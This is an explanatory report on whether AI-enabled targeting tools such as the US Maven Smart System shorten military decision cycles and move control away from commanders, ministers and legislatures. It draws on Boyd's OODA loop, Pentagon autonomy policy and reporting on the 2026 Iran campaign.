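# How AI-enabled targeting and decision speed affect military and political control

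## What military and political control mean, and how speed could move them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, pick out possible targets, suggest weapons for them and speed orders to the units that strike. Much of its appeal is speed, because software can go through images and intercepted messages far faster than a staff of analysts can. A commander who strikes sooner leaves an opponent less time to react, and may also leave less time for the lawyers, ministers and legislators whose job is to restrain the use of force. This report uses "the transfer claim" for the idea that such speed moves control over outcomes to those who hold the technology and away from everyone else. Whether the claim is true became a practical question in 2026, when the United States used AI tools to manage data for strikes on Iran that hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours,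 according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

### The kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military name for the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The shortest version, in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, has three actions: identify, track, engage. A planned air campaign involves a good deal of staff work before anyone fires. Defense One (2026) described the sequence in an American headquarters:

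1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A weaponeer, the specialist in munitions, pairs targets with the weapons available.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes.
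5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into air tasking orders, which assign missions to units.

Aircrews or missile units then attack, and analysts assess the damage.

Somebody can change the outcome at most of these steps. An intelligence officer can add a clinic to the no-strike list, and a lawyer can warn that a strike would kill too many civilians. Cutting hours from the chain may therefore remove chances to reconsider, but it may remove none if those hours were spent copying coordinates from one program to another.

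AI can enter the chain as advice or as part of a weapon. A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then approves. Such systems date from the 1970s and at first relied on elaborate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer ones learn patterns from large datasets, recognise tanks or soldiers in live sensor feeds, and can rank possible courses of action. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, as a decision-support program. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says the US military now uses such systems at combatant command headquarters around the world.

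An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on such weapons and expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. Software that proposes a thousand targets to a human planner therefore seems to fall outside the directive, although it may do more to speed up a campaign than any single drone. Just Security describes a similar gap between the Pentagon's definitions, which concentrate on the weapon, and the Iran war, in which AI automated or advised on parts of the kill chain before and after weapons fired. Those definitions could change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and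 ordered yearly reviews.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public discussion of human involvement mostly uses two phrases. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon can attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that the person has selected. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses these phrases for the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and human-supervised categories, respectively, and adds "out of the loop" for full autonomy. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised weapons.

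The difference matters most when operators run out of time, because if they do nothing, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it. The same hardware can work either way. Just Security recounts that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each engagement.

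Officials rely on the phrase "human in the loop". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said of the Iran operations that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Yet the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy before the 2023 revision, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this as broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, without requiring manual control, and notes that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Defense One describes a stricter rule, under which humans must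 select all targets. The looser reading fits the directive better, since the text sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. Under either reading, the rule leaves open how much time the human has and how much he or she can see.

### Control, and who may hold it

The claim that speed transfers control uses "control" to mean the ability to change an outcome on purpose, with enough information and in time. A clerk who mistypes a coordinate changes the outcome by accident and so does not control it. An officer who can cancel a strike but does not know what is at the coordinates lacks the information to decide whether to cancel it. A legislature that learns of the strike the next morning may have full legal authority over the war, but it has learned too late to stop that strike.

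Other sources define control differently. In its June memorandum the White House defined "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to correct them as needed. This is a property of the system, which can have it even when its operator is not the minister who answers for the war. Military doctrine defines control more narrowly still. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine, in which control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do, while command carries responsibility, authority and accountability. A commander can formally keep all of these and still have no time to exercise them. Diplomats have also struggled with the term, and the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

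Military control is the control that commanders and operators have over how a force fights. A commander chooses which targets to pursue and what risks to accept, and an operator can refuse or abort a single attack. Political control is the control that elected leaders, legislatures and courts have over whether and why a state uses force, and within what limits. A political leader can start, limit or end a campaign, and a legislature can withhold money or authority and call ministers to account.

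Suppliers and adversaries are outside this hierarchy but can also affect the outcome. A supplier, meaning a company that provides the software, models or networks a military system depends on, might withdraw or alter its product. To prevent this, the White House ordered agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An adversary can hide, strike back or refuse to give in.

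The total amount of this kind of control can vary. Several people may each be able to stop the same strike, or nobody may be able to.

### The timing condition

Time enters through two quantities. Response time, R, is how long a person or body needs to understand a proposed action and stop or change it. The intervention window, W, is the time between the proposed action becoming visible and its becoming irreversible. A person can stop the action only if

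R ≤ W.

In an example with invented figures, an operator needs 1 minute to check and cancel a proposed strike, a military lawyer needs 20 minutes, a minister 6 hours and a legislature 30 days. All of them learn of the proposal when it becomes visible, and the window for cancelling it shrinks from 24 hours to 10 minutes.

| Who | Response time | Window of 24 hours | Window of 1 hour | Window of 10 minutes |
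|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 minute | In time | In time | In time |
| Military lawyer | 20 minutes | In time | In time | Too late |
| Minister | 6 hours | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Legislature | 30 days | Too late | Too late | Too late |

With 24 hours, three of the four can still intervene, but with 10 minutes only the operator can. The legislature was too slow from the start, so faster targeting did not reduce its control over this particular strike. Shortening the window excludes someone only when it drops below the time they need to intervene. Cutting it from 24 hours to 7 excludes nobody, while cutting it from 7 hours to 5 excludes the minister.

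Stopping a strike requires acting in time, but that alone is not enough. The lawyer in the American sequence is an adviser, and can stop a strike only by persuading the commander. News of a proposal may also arrive late. If someone hears of it after a delay D, the condition becomes D + R ≤ W. A minister who needs 6 hours but hears of a strike 20 hours into a 24-hour window has only 4 left. The number of proposals matters too. If ten arrive together and each takes a minute to check, they use up the operator's whole 10 minutes, and an eleventh gets no proper check. If a weapon with a human in the loop fires as soon as the operator approves, that approval may close the window for everyone else.

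Response times can also fall. If software gathers the evidence on a target and cuts the lawyer's review from 20 minutes to 8, the lawyer can finish within a 10-minute window. AI therefore threatens a reviewer's control only where it shortens the window below the time the reviewer needs with the software's help. Wood and colleagues note, however, that the way a system frames the options can undermine careful judgment. A lawyer who finishes in 8 minutes because the screen made the case look simple has not really completed the review in time.

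The time political leaders have to object to a target also depends on when they first see it. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as calling the opening of the Iran campaign the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against its target set. Political leaders who saw that target list early could have had ample time to object to a target, even if the final hours went quickly. They would not have that early opportunity with a target that software finds mid-campaign.

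### Rules set beforehand

People who cannot decide in the time available can still constrain the action through rules they set earlier. A month before the war, the minister can spend six hours deciding that no strike may hit a power station. The legislature can use its 30 days to outlaw a type of weapon or cap a campaign's funding. Rules can also loosen limits on action. Under pre-delegation, a superior authorises a subordinate or a machine in advance to act when stated conditions are met.

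The Pentagon's directive largely works this way. Weapons it covers must complete their attacks within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or request more input from the operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. Such attacks may leave only seconds to respond, so a person has to make the decision earlier, when choosing to switch the system on.

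People who write rules have to foresee the situations in which they will apply. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, and the officer who approved the attack expected them to be in formation.

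Someone must also check that the rules are followed. According to the Congressional Research Service, American law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about changes to the directive within 30 days, to report to them each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of waivers. Legislators can use this information when they write new laws, but these requirements do not give them the power to veto a strike.

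### The transfer claim in four premises

Set out in these terms, the transfer claim consists of four premises:

1. AI shortens the decision cycle, the repeated sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
2. The faster side gains control over its opponent and over the war's outcome.
3. Shorter intervention windows take control from those who need time.
4. What they lose passes to those who hold the technology.

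Each of these claims can be true without the others. AI could cut targeting from hours to seconds, yet an enemy that hides well and accepts heavy losses could keep fighting. Speed could win wars even if it comes from better radios and staff work and AI adds little. Ministers could lose their chance to intervene because missiles fly faster, with no AI involved. If secrecy shuts officials out, they could lose control to the people who run the software even when the pace of the war stays the same.

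The premises also support different arguments. The argument that AI gives one state power over another depends on whether AI shortens the decision cycle and whether the shorter cycle gives that state an advantage. The argument that AI shifts power within a state depends on whether the time for decisions becomes shorter than slower bodies need and whether someone else gains the power those bodies lose. This second argument does not depend on whether the state wins its war.

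Public statements tend to run these claims together. Cooper said in March 2026 that AI tools can turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds, as DefenseScoop reported. If he is right, that supports only the premise about the decision cycle. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepted that this speed gave the United States an advantage in tempo, but also claimed that it had squeezed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". That second claim is about reviewers, and it needs separate evidence of how long they had and what they did with the time. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by the undergraduate Anisha Mohammed in the Oxford Political Review, argues that leaders keep their formal authority while the time to deliberate shrinks. She blames political institutions more than the technology and proposes that they restore delay through mandatory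 reviews and pauses before high-risk decisions; if that can work, losing the time to deliberate is partly a choice.

The hardest premise to establish is probably that lost control passes to those who hold the technology. Suppose the time to decide falls to 10 minutes, the minister no longer takes part, and the operator approves proposals faster than he can understand them. The minister has lost control without the operator gaining it. Control passes to someone only if the system gives them a new ability to change the outcome on purpose. "Those who hold the technology" may also mean the government that bought it, the command that runs it or the supplier that maintains it. The White House's order against suppliers with an off switch shows that these groups' interests can conflict.

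## The decision cycle in military theory

Two parts of the transfer claim, that AI shortens the decision cycle and that the faster side gains control over its opponent, draw on John Boyd's ideas. Boyd, an American fighter pilot, retired from the US Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and then spent years giving briefings on why armies win and lose. He divided decision-making into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. This "OODA loop" has since become a popular way to explain how AI could help armed forces act faster, as Daniels (2021) notes in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*.

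### Boyd's briefings

Boyd published very little. He taught from slides, which he revised constantly. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), had seen 19 versions of them. This is one reason people still disagree about what Boyd meant.

Boyd's ideas began with dogfights. He wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy more quickly than its opponent while turning more tightly. Its pilot could then choose when to fight, or slow so abruptly that a pursuer overshot. Boyd called these sudden changes "fast transients". In "Patterns of Conflict", his longest briefing, he applied the idea to war. He wrote that to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action.

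A hypothetical case shows what getting inside a loop means. A defending commander needs six hours to find the enemy's tanks, work out where they are heading and move his reserves to block them. If the tanks change direction every four hours, his reserves keep arriving where the tanks used to be. Like a slow minister, he cannot intervene in time because the situation changes before he can finish responding.

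Boyd argued that an adversary who cannot form a mental picture that fits events responds late and also becomes confused, overreacting to some threats and underreacting to others. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, adds that Boyd saw an opponent as a system with several centres of strength, whose weak points often lie in the connections between them. Breaking those connections could set off a cascade that collapses the whole system.

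A force can get inside its opponent's loop by slowing the opponent down, without speeding up itself. Boyd aimed to compress his own side's time and stretch out the adversary's, and he listed ways to do the latter, such as distorting what the adversary observes and impeding his actions. If false radio traffic raised the defender's response time from six hours to ten, the tanks could turn only every eight hours and still stay ahead. Tempo, the rate at which a force completes decision cycles relative to its opponent, therefore depends on deception and jamming as well as fast computers. Hammond also explains that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down.

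### Orientation and feedback

Boyd first drew the OODA loop in June 1995, late in his life, for a short briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing". In 1989 he was still describing a simple sequence of four steps, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about his work.

Orientation is at the centre of that sketch, according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*. Orientation is how people make sense of what they observe, and Boyd thought that genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experience and new information all shaped it. For example, two radar operators may see the same unidentified aircraft on their screens. If one has spent a month under air attack and the other has worked only at a quiet civilian airport, they will probably interpret it differently, and a faster display would not show which of them is right.

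Arrows also run between the steps in both directions. The results of an action feed back into observation, so people can correct a mistaken picture. But orientation guides what they look for, so a mistaken picture can also lead them to miss the evidence against it. Another arrow runs directly from orientation to action. Experienced people can often act without making an explicit decision, so a skilled unit may be quick because it skips that step rather than because it completes all four faster.

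Boyd's followers use the term "incestuous amplification" for cases where orientation distorts observation. According to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, causing it in an opponent is essential to getting inside his loop, but a force can also inflict it on itself, as the writer believes the United States did when choosing targets for drone strikes. Such a force could complete its loop very quickly and still hit the wrong people each time.

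Osinga (2005) traced the scientific and philosophical reading behind Boyd's ideas in *Science, Strategy and War*, and has also defended Boyd against the charge that the loop is simplistic. According to Johnson's summary of that defence in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), Boyd meant the loop to help explain how commanders and organisations adapt to new circumstances, not as a tested model or a complete theory of victory. This is a fair reply to critics of the four-step diagram, but it also weakens the case of anyone who cites Boyd as proof that speed wins wars, because an analogy cannot prove this.

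### "The faster side wins"

The popular version of the theory leaves out most of this and holds that whoever completes the four steps faster will win. Hammond recalls that after the 1991 Gulf War, commanders and news presenters attributed the American victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". Boyd is partly responsible for this version. In his slides from the 1980s, he explicitly recommends a faster tempo, and someone who had read only those could reasonably conclude that speed mattered most.

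Michael Raska, a Singapore-based scholar of military technology, argues for combining the loop with AI. In RSIS's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), he writes that commanders have more information than they can absorb and often only seconds to use it. AI can process in seconds drone footage that human operators might need hours to go through, and he credits this with helping Ukrainian forces strike threats before Russian forces could respond. He expects that over the next two decades "super-OODA loops" will run almost instantaneously. Machines would intercept hypersonic missiles under rules people had set beforehand, and groups of uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre faster than an enemy could detect and counter.

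Some writers go further and use "hyperwar" to mean combat at machine speed. Daniels cites a 2017 article by Anderson, Husain and Rosner for the idea that commanders may one day authorise AI to make lethal decisions far faster than people can. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, foresees a "battlefield singularity" at which war moves faster than people can think, although he told Luisa Rodriguez that he expects this to take decades.

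In *Untying the OODA Loop*, White (2026), of the U.S. Army War College, argues that some systems already no longer follow the loop. They use what he calls "predict-act", in which software forecasts an event and responds automatically once its confidence passes a preset level. His examples include the Phalanx gun, which defends ships, and Israel's Iron Dome. Both predict where an incoming threat will be and fire at it. The commander makes the decision before the attack, by choosing the confidence level. White supports requiring near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accepting less in fast defensive fighting. He also warns that an enemy could trigger a response it wants by feeding the sensors false data.

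Chinese military writers have reached similar conclusions. According to Johnson, an article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, argues that AI will automate the loop for commanding autonomous weapons and that machines will increasingly replace human observation and judgment. The article stresses training and the connection between people and machines. Johnson criticises both the article and the Pentagon for saying too little about the strategic consequences.

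### From tempo to control

The popular version of the theory is a chain of four claims. Technology shortens a force's decision cycle. The force can then act again before its opponent has adjusted to its last move. The opponent becomes confused, and the faster force uses that confusion to get the outcome it wants.

The claim that technology shortens the cycle is the easiest to support with examples, but speeding up one step may do little to shorten the whole cycle. Suppose a headquarters takes two hours to observe, six to orient, three to decide and one to act, for a total of twelve. Software that cuts orientation from six hours to 30 minutes makes that step twelve times as fast, but the full cycle still takes six and a half hours. If the software also produces so many new leads that deciding takes five hours instead of three, the cycle takes eight and a half.

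Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give an economic reason to expect this kind of congestion. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information from available data. When something becomes cheaper, its complements become more valuable, as cheap bread raises demand for butter. The complements of prediction are good data and judgment, by which they mean deciding what outcomes are worth. Software can estimate the probability that a building is a command post, but someone still has to decide how much a command post is worth and how many civilian deaths would be too many.

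Their earlier report, Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), finds the same pattern in military history. Industrial machinery automated movement and firepower, and digital technology then automated much of the collection of information. Each change put strain on other parts of the loop. Guided weapons let smaller forces do more, for instance, but they also required more complicated command. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to help most where data are plentiful and goals are clear:

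| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and can cause targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines do best together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

Missile defence arguably belongs in the top left, since the aim is obvious and radar supplies steady data. This may explain why so many of the advocates' best examples come from it. Goldfarb and Lindsay think such conditions are rare in war, while Raska and the hyperwar writers expect much more of war to resemble them, and this difference matters more than any disagreement about how fast the software runs.

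AI can also shorten the cycle by leaving out part of orientation. Johnson mainly objects that machine learning finds patterns in past data, whereas wars rarely repeat themselves and opponents adapt. He argues that people can reason their way to the best explanation of something new, while an algorithm may keep pursuing a goal that no longer fits the situation. He thinks limiting AI to small tactical tasks would not solve the problem, because tactical decisions can have strategic effects. Readers who commented on White's essay argued similarly that an AI-generated picture of the battlefield is a better-organised observation, and that treating it as orientation skips the stage at which people question their assumptions.

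Some of Johnson's argument may be out of date. The capable AI systems he cites from before 2022 played computer games or flew simulated dogfights, and White reports that the US military has since flown an AI-controlled aircraft against human pilots in the air. Johnson's claim that machines cannot cope with new situations is therefore weaker than it was. His point about opponents has weakened less, because a clever enemy can try to surprise a capable system as well as a poor one.

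A force that greatly shortens its decision cycle may still not be able to act before its opponent can respond. If both sides halve their cycle times, neither becomes faster relative to the other, but ministers and lawyers on both sides have less time to intervene. Daniels adds that rivals with comparable resources may have access to similar technology. He also warns against assuming that an adversary thinks as one's own side does, and suggests that a force could go through its cycle so quickly that it loses track of what the adversary is doing. It might do better to wait for the right moment.

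A large force cannot set a single tempo for everyone. Boyd wrote that decision cycles take longer at higher levels of an organisation, and that the faster cycles below must fit within the slower ones above for the organisation to stay coherent. A battery that can find new targets every ten minutes gains little from doing so if the division's plan changes only twice a day. Mission command concerns how much freedom the battery should have between those changes.

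The claim about confusion assumes an opponent who has to keep responding, such as a tank commander trying to block a breakthrough. Guerrillas can hide their weapons and wait a month, and the attacker's rapid decisions may not affect them at all. *Speed versus Quickness* quotes a North Vietnamese saying, "the Americans may control the clocks, but we control the time." Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect opponents to change the problem that the AI has learned to solve, for example by corrupting its data or by attacking the unity of an alliance instead of its tanks. Conflicts could then become longer and less decisive. Greenwood and Hoffman admire Boyd, but in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* they fault his contempt for battles of attrition, which armies sometimes cannot avoid. A badly confused army can still have enough men and shells to continue such a battle.

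Confusing an opponent is different from controlling him. Boyd predicted that confused adversaries would overreact. A general who has lost contact with his headquarters may surrender, but he may also shell a city or attack a neutral country. The faster side has then influenced events, though perhaps not as it intended. In Hammond's account of Boyd, the enemy has to choose to end the conflict before anyone can win it.

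Johnson cites Storr (2001) and Hasik (2013) for the criticism that Boyd's loop offers little beyond small tactical encounters such as air combat, and is of minimal use for managing an insurgency, a civil war or a nuclear confrontation. A dogfight ends when one pilot shoots the other down, but the losing side in a war can replace its pilots, find allies or refuse to negotiate. The results of actual campaigns are needed to show how often speed prevents this.

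### Trading accuracy for speed

Making decisions faster can reduce their overall benefit if accuracy falls. Suppose a headquarters gains one point for each correct decision and loses one for each error. If it works carefully, it makes four decisions a day and gets 80% right, so it can expect 3.2 correct decisions and 0.8 errors, a net gain of 2.4 points. If it rushes, it makes eight decisions a day but gets only 55% right, so it can expect 4.4 correct decisions and 3.6 errors. Its net gain is then 0.8 points, two-thirds less than when it works carefully.

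More generally, if a force makes *n* decisions, a share *p* of them are correct and each error costs *c* points, its net gain is

n × [p − c(1 − p)].

The cost of an error makes a large difference:

| Cost of an error | Net gain from four decisions, 80% correct | Net gain from eight decisions, 55% correct | Accuracy at which eight decisions match four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 50% |
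| 1 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 65% |
| 3 | 0.8 | −6.4 | 77.5% |

When errors do little harm, the rushed headquarters does better. Firing an interceptor at a decoy might be that kind of error, so long as interceptors are plentiful. When an error does three times as much harm as a correct decision does good, doubling the pace helps only if accuracy stays above 77.5%, and the rushed headquarters would do better to make no decisions at all. The harm from striking a crowded shelter could easily be much more than three times the benefit of striking a truck.

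Speed is also an advantage when slow decisions come too late to matter. If a late decision scores zero, the careful headquarters scores lower than the rushed one once more than two-thirds of its decisions are late, even if each error still loses only the original one point. A crew defending a ship against missiles may well be in that position, unlike an air staff choosing which bridges to bomb next week.

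Advocates of AI can reply that there is no trade-off, because good software may be both faster and more accurate. Eight decisions a day at 80% accuracy would give a net gain of 4.8, twice that of the careful headquarters. Faster feedback could also reveal mistakes while there is still time to correct them. Both replies are sound if the software stays accurate, which an enemy will try to prevent. The calculation also treats every decision as equally important and independent of the others. In practice, one false assumption about where civilians are sheltering can spoil a hundred decisions, and a faster headquarters will make those decisions sooner.

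### Evidence from combat

There is little firm evidence that faster decisions alone produce better results in combat. Johnson says the OODA concept struggles to meet social-science standards, including falsifiability and robust empirical support.

Boyd argued mainly from history. He listed three examples for his claim about tempo: Germany's defeat of France in 1940, the American F-86 fighter against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. In all three, the side he considered quicker succeeded. Hammond writes that Boyd read backwards through military history, from the Second World War to the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu, looking for what winners had in common. This method can suggest a theory, but it does not show how many quick armies lost. The reasoning may also be circular if historians decide which side was "inside" the other's loop by who won.

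The theory should be strongest in air combat, but kill ratios cannot separate the speed of a pilot's decisions from the quality of his training, his missiles or his opponents. Hammond reports that the American kill ratio against MiGs fell from 10 to 1 in Korea to nearly 1 to 1 in Vietnam. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, gives several causes for the poor results in Vietnam, including patchy radar coverage, rigid tactics and a main air-to-air missile, the Sparrow, that succeeded less than 12% of the time. He says performance improved dramatically after the US Navy began its Top Gun programme of realistic combat training in 1969. This fits Boyd's emphasis on orientation, since training changes how pilots interpret what they see.

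Simulations could isolate decision speed more cleanly. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation. That finding is more about crises between two fast sides than about which side wins. A direct test of Boyd's claim would time both sides' decisions, judge their accuracy without reference to the result, and compare forces with similar weapons and training. Large air exercises such as the US Air Force's Red Flag, which has simulated high-stress combat since 1975, might supply suitable data on individual engagements, but they could not show whether an enemy who loses those engagements would give up the war.

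## How AI shortens the targeting process

According to the transfer claim, AI makes a force faster, and that speed can give it an advantage. Much of the public evidence that AI increases speed comes from one American program, the Maven Smart System.

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018, and Palantir, an American data-analytics company, replaced it. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains that the name now covers two products. NGA Maven analyses images and belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite pictures for the US government. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines those images with other intelligence and lets staff plan strikes on the same screen.

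The platform has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands a month later (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of the new users may never deal with a target, because the Pentagon now also uses the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting data (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

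### One target's path through the system

Suppose an enemy missile launcher stands under trees beside a road, and an American headquarters is looking for it.

The search starts with data, and in 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* takes that figure from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that the number has since grown. Sources relevant to a target can include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before Maven, analysts gathered such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. They also had far more images than they could review. An executive of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day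 of the company's images.

Computer-vision models search the incoming pictures for objects they have been trained to recognise. When one detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on the analyst's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The yellow box marks a statistical guess, so one might also appear around a fuel tanker in the same shade. NGA receives millions of detections a day, according to its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). People cannot examine them all, so software also helps select which ones they see.

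An analyst then checks the label, perhaps by opening drone video of the same spot. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward, and concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous. It bases that conclusion on how the interface works and gives no error rates.

Once the analyst has confirmed the launcher, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them. A planner can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. If a farmhouse stands nearby, the planner also needs an estimate of the harm to the people inside. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimates among the targeting tasks that AI-enabled tools perform or assist, so software may produce that estimate too.

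Maven then sends the request up the chain of command for approval. The order goes to the firing unit, and analysts then watch the site through the same feeds and record their damage assessment in the system. If the launcher has survived, they start the process again.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do targeting work in "about eight or nine systems", moving detections between them by hand. In September he put the number at "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Some of the time saved comes from putting everything on one screen, which does not require AI.

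A headquarters that gets faster after installing Maven has not necessarily got faster because of AI, since much of the gain could come from putting data in a shared database. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that were true of an eight-hour search, software that made the analysis ten times faster would save about 13 minutes, while a shared database that made the gathering ten times faster would save about seven hours. Cukor was probably giving an impression rather than a measurement, and AI also speeds up some of the gathering, because computer vision spares people from searching through images.

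### What language models add

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, let staff question military software in ordinary English. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a demonstration in which software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks what unit it might be, and the chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures and then ask for courses of action. The chatbot proposes an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst passes the options to a commander. After the commander chooses, the software plots routes for troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

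Labelling a tank is mostly observation in Boyd's sense, whereas working out what the tank is doing there is orientation. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. A mistake about intent is harder to catch than a mislabelled lorry, because nobody can check it by zooming in on an image.

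Palantir's demonstrations show what the company designed the tools to do, but do not measure how well they do it. There is better evidence that people use them. Defense Department users went through 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day during the Iran campaign, officials said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The total does not show how much of that text concerned targets. The underlying model was Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon, which had replaced Claude by October 2026, according to the Palantir executive quoted by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

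During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool in Maven that summarises the previous 24 hours of movements in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports an official's claim that this used to take four to five hours of staff time, but notes that nobody has independently verified the savings. If the official's figures are right, the summary now arrives about a thousand times faster. With half an hour of checking by an officer, the whole process is only eight to ten times faster. Checking time probably matters more for a target than for a cargo report.

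Some intelligence may reach commanders without a human check. According to Tom's Hardware, Whitworth announced that from June 2026 Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing it.

### The performance claims

Nearly all published figures on Maven's speed come from people who built, run, use or sell it. They may still be accurate, but several have grown as people repeated them.

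The largest reported gain is tenfold from computer vision and a further fivefold from language models. CSIS takes it from an anonymous official in Manson's book who works at NGA, which produced Maven's computer-vision models. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, drawing on an excerpt from the book, reports that the number of targets rose from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, then 5,000. These figures measure how many targets a force handles in a day, which a headquarters could increase by working on many targets in parallel, even if each one took as long as before. The figure of 5,000 is best read as capacity, since Stanley's own total for the Iran campaign, 13,000 targets in 38 days, averages about 340 a day. American forces did hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day, but General Caine's account of months and years of planning suggests that they had found many of these long before.

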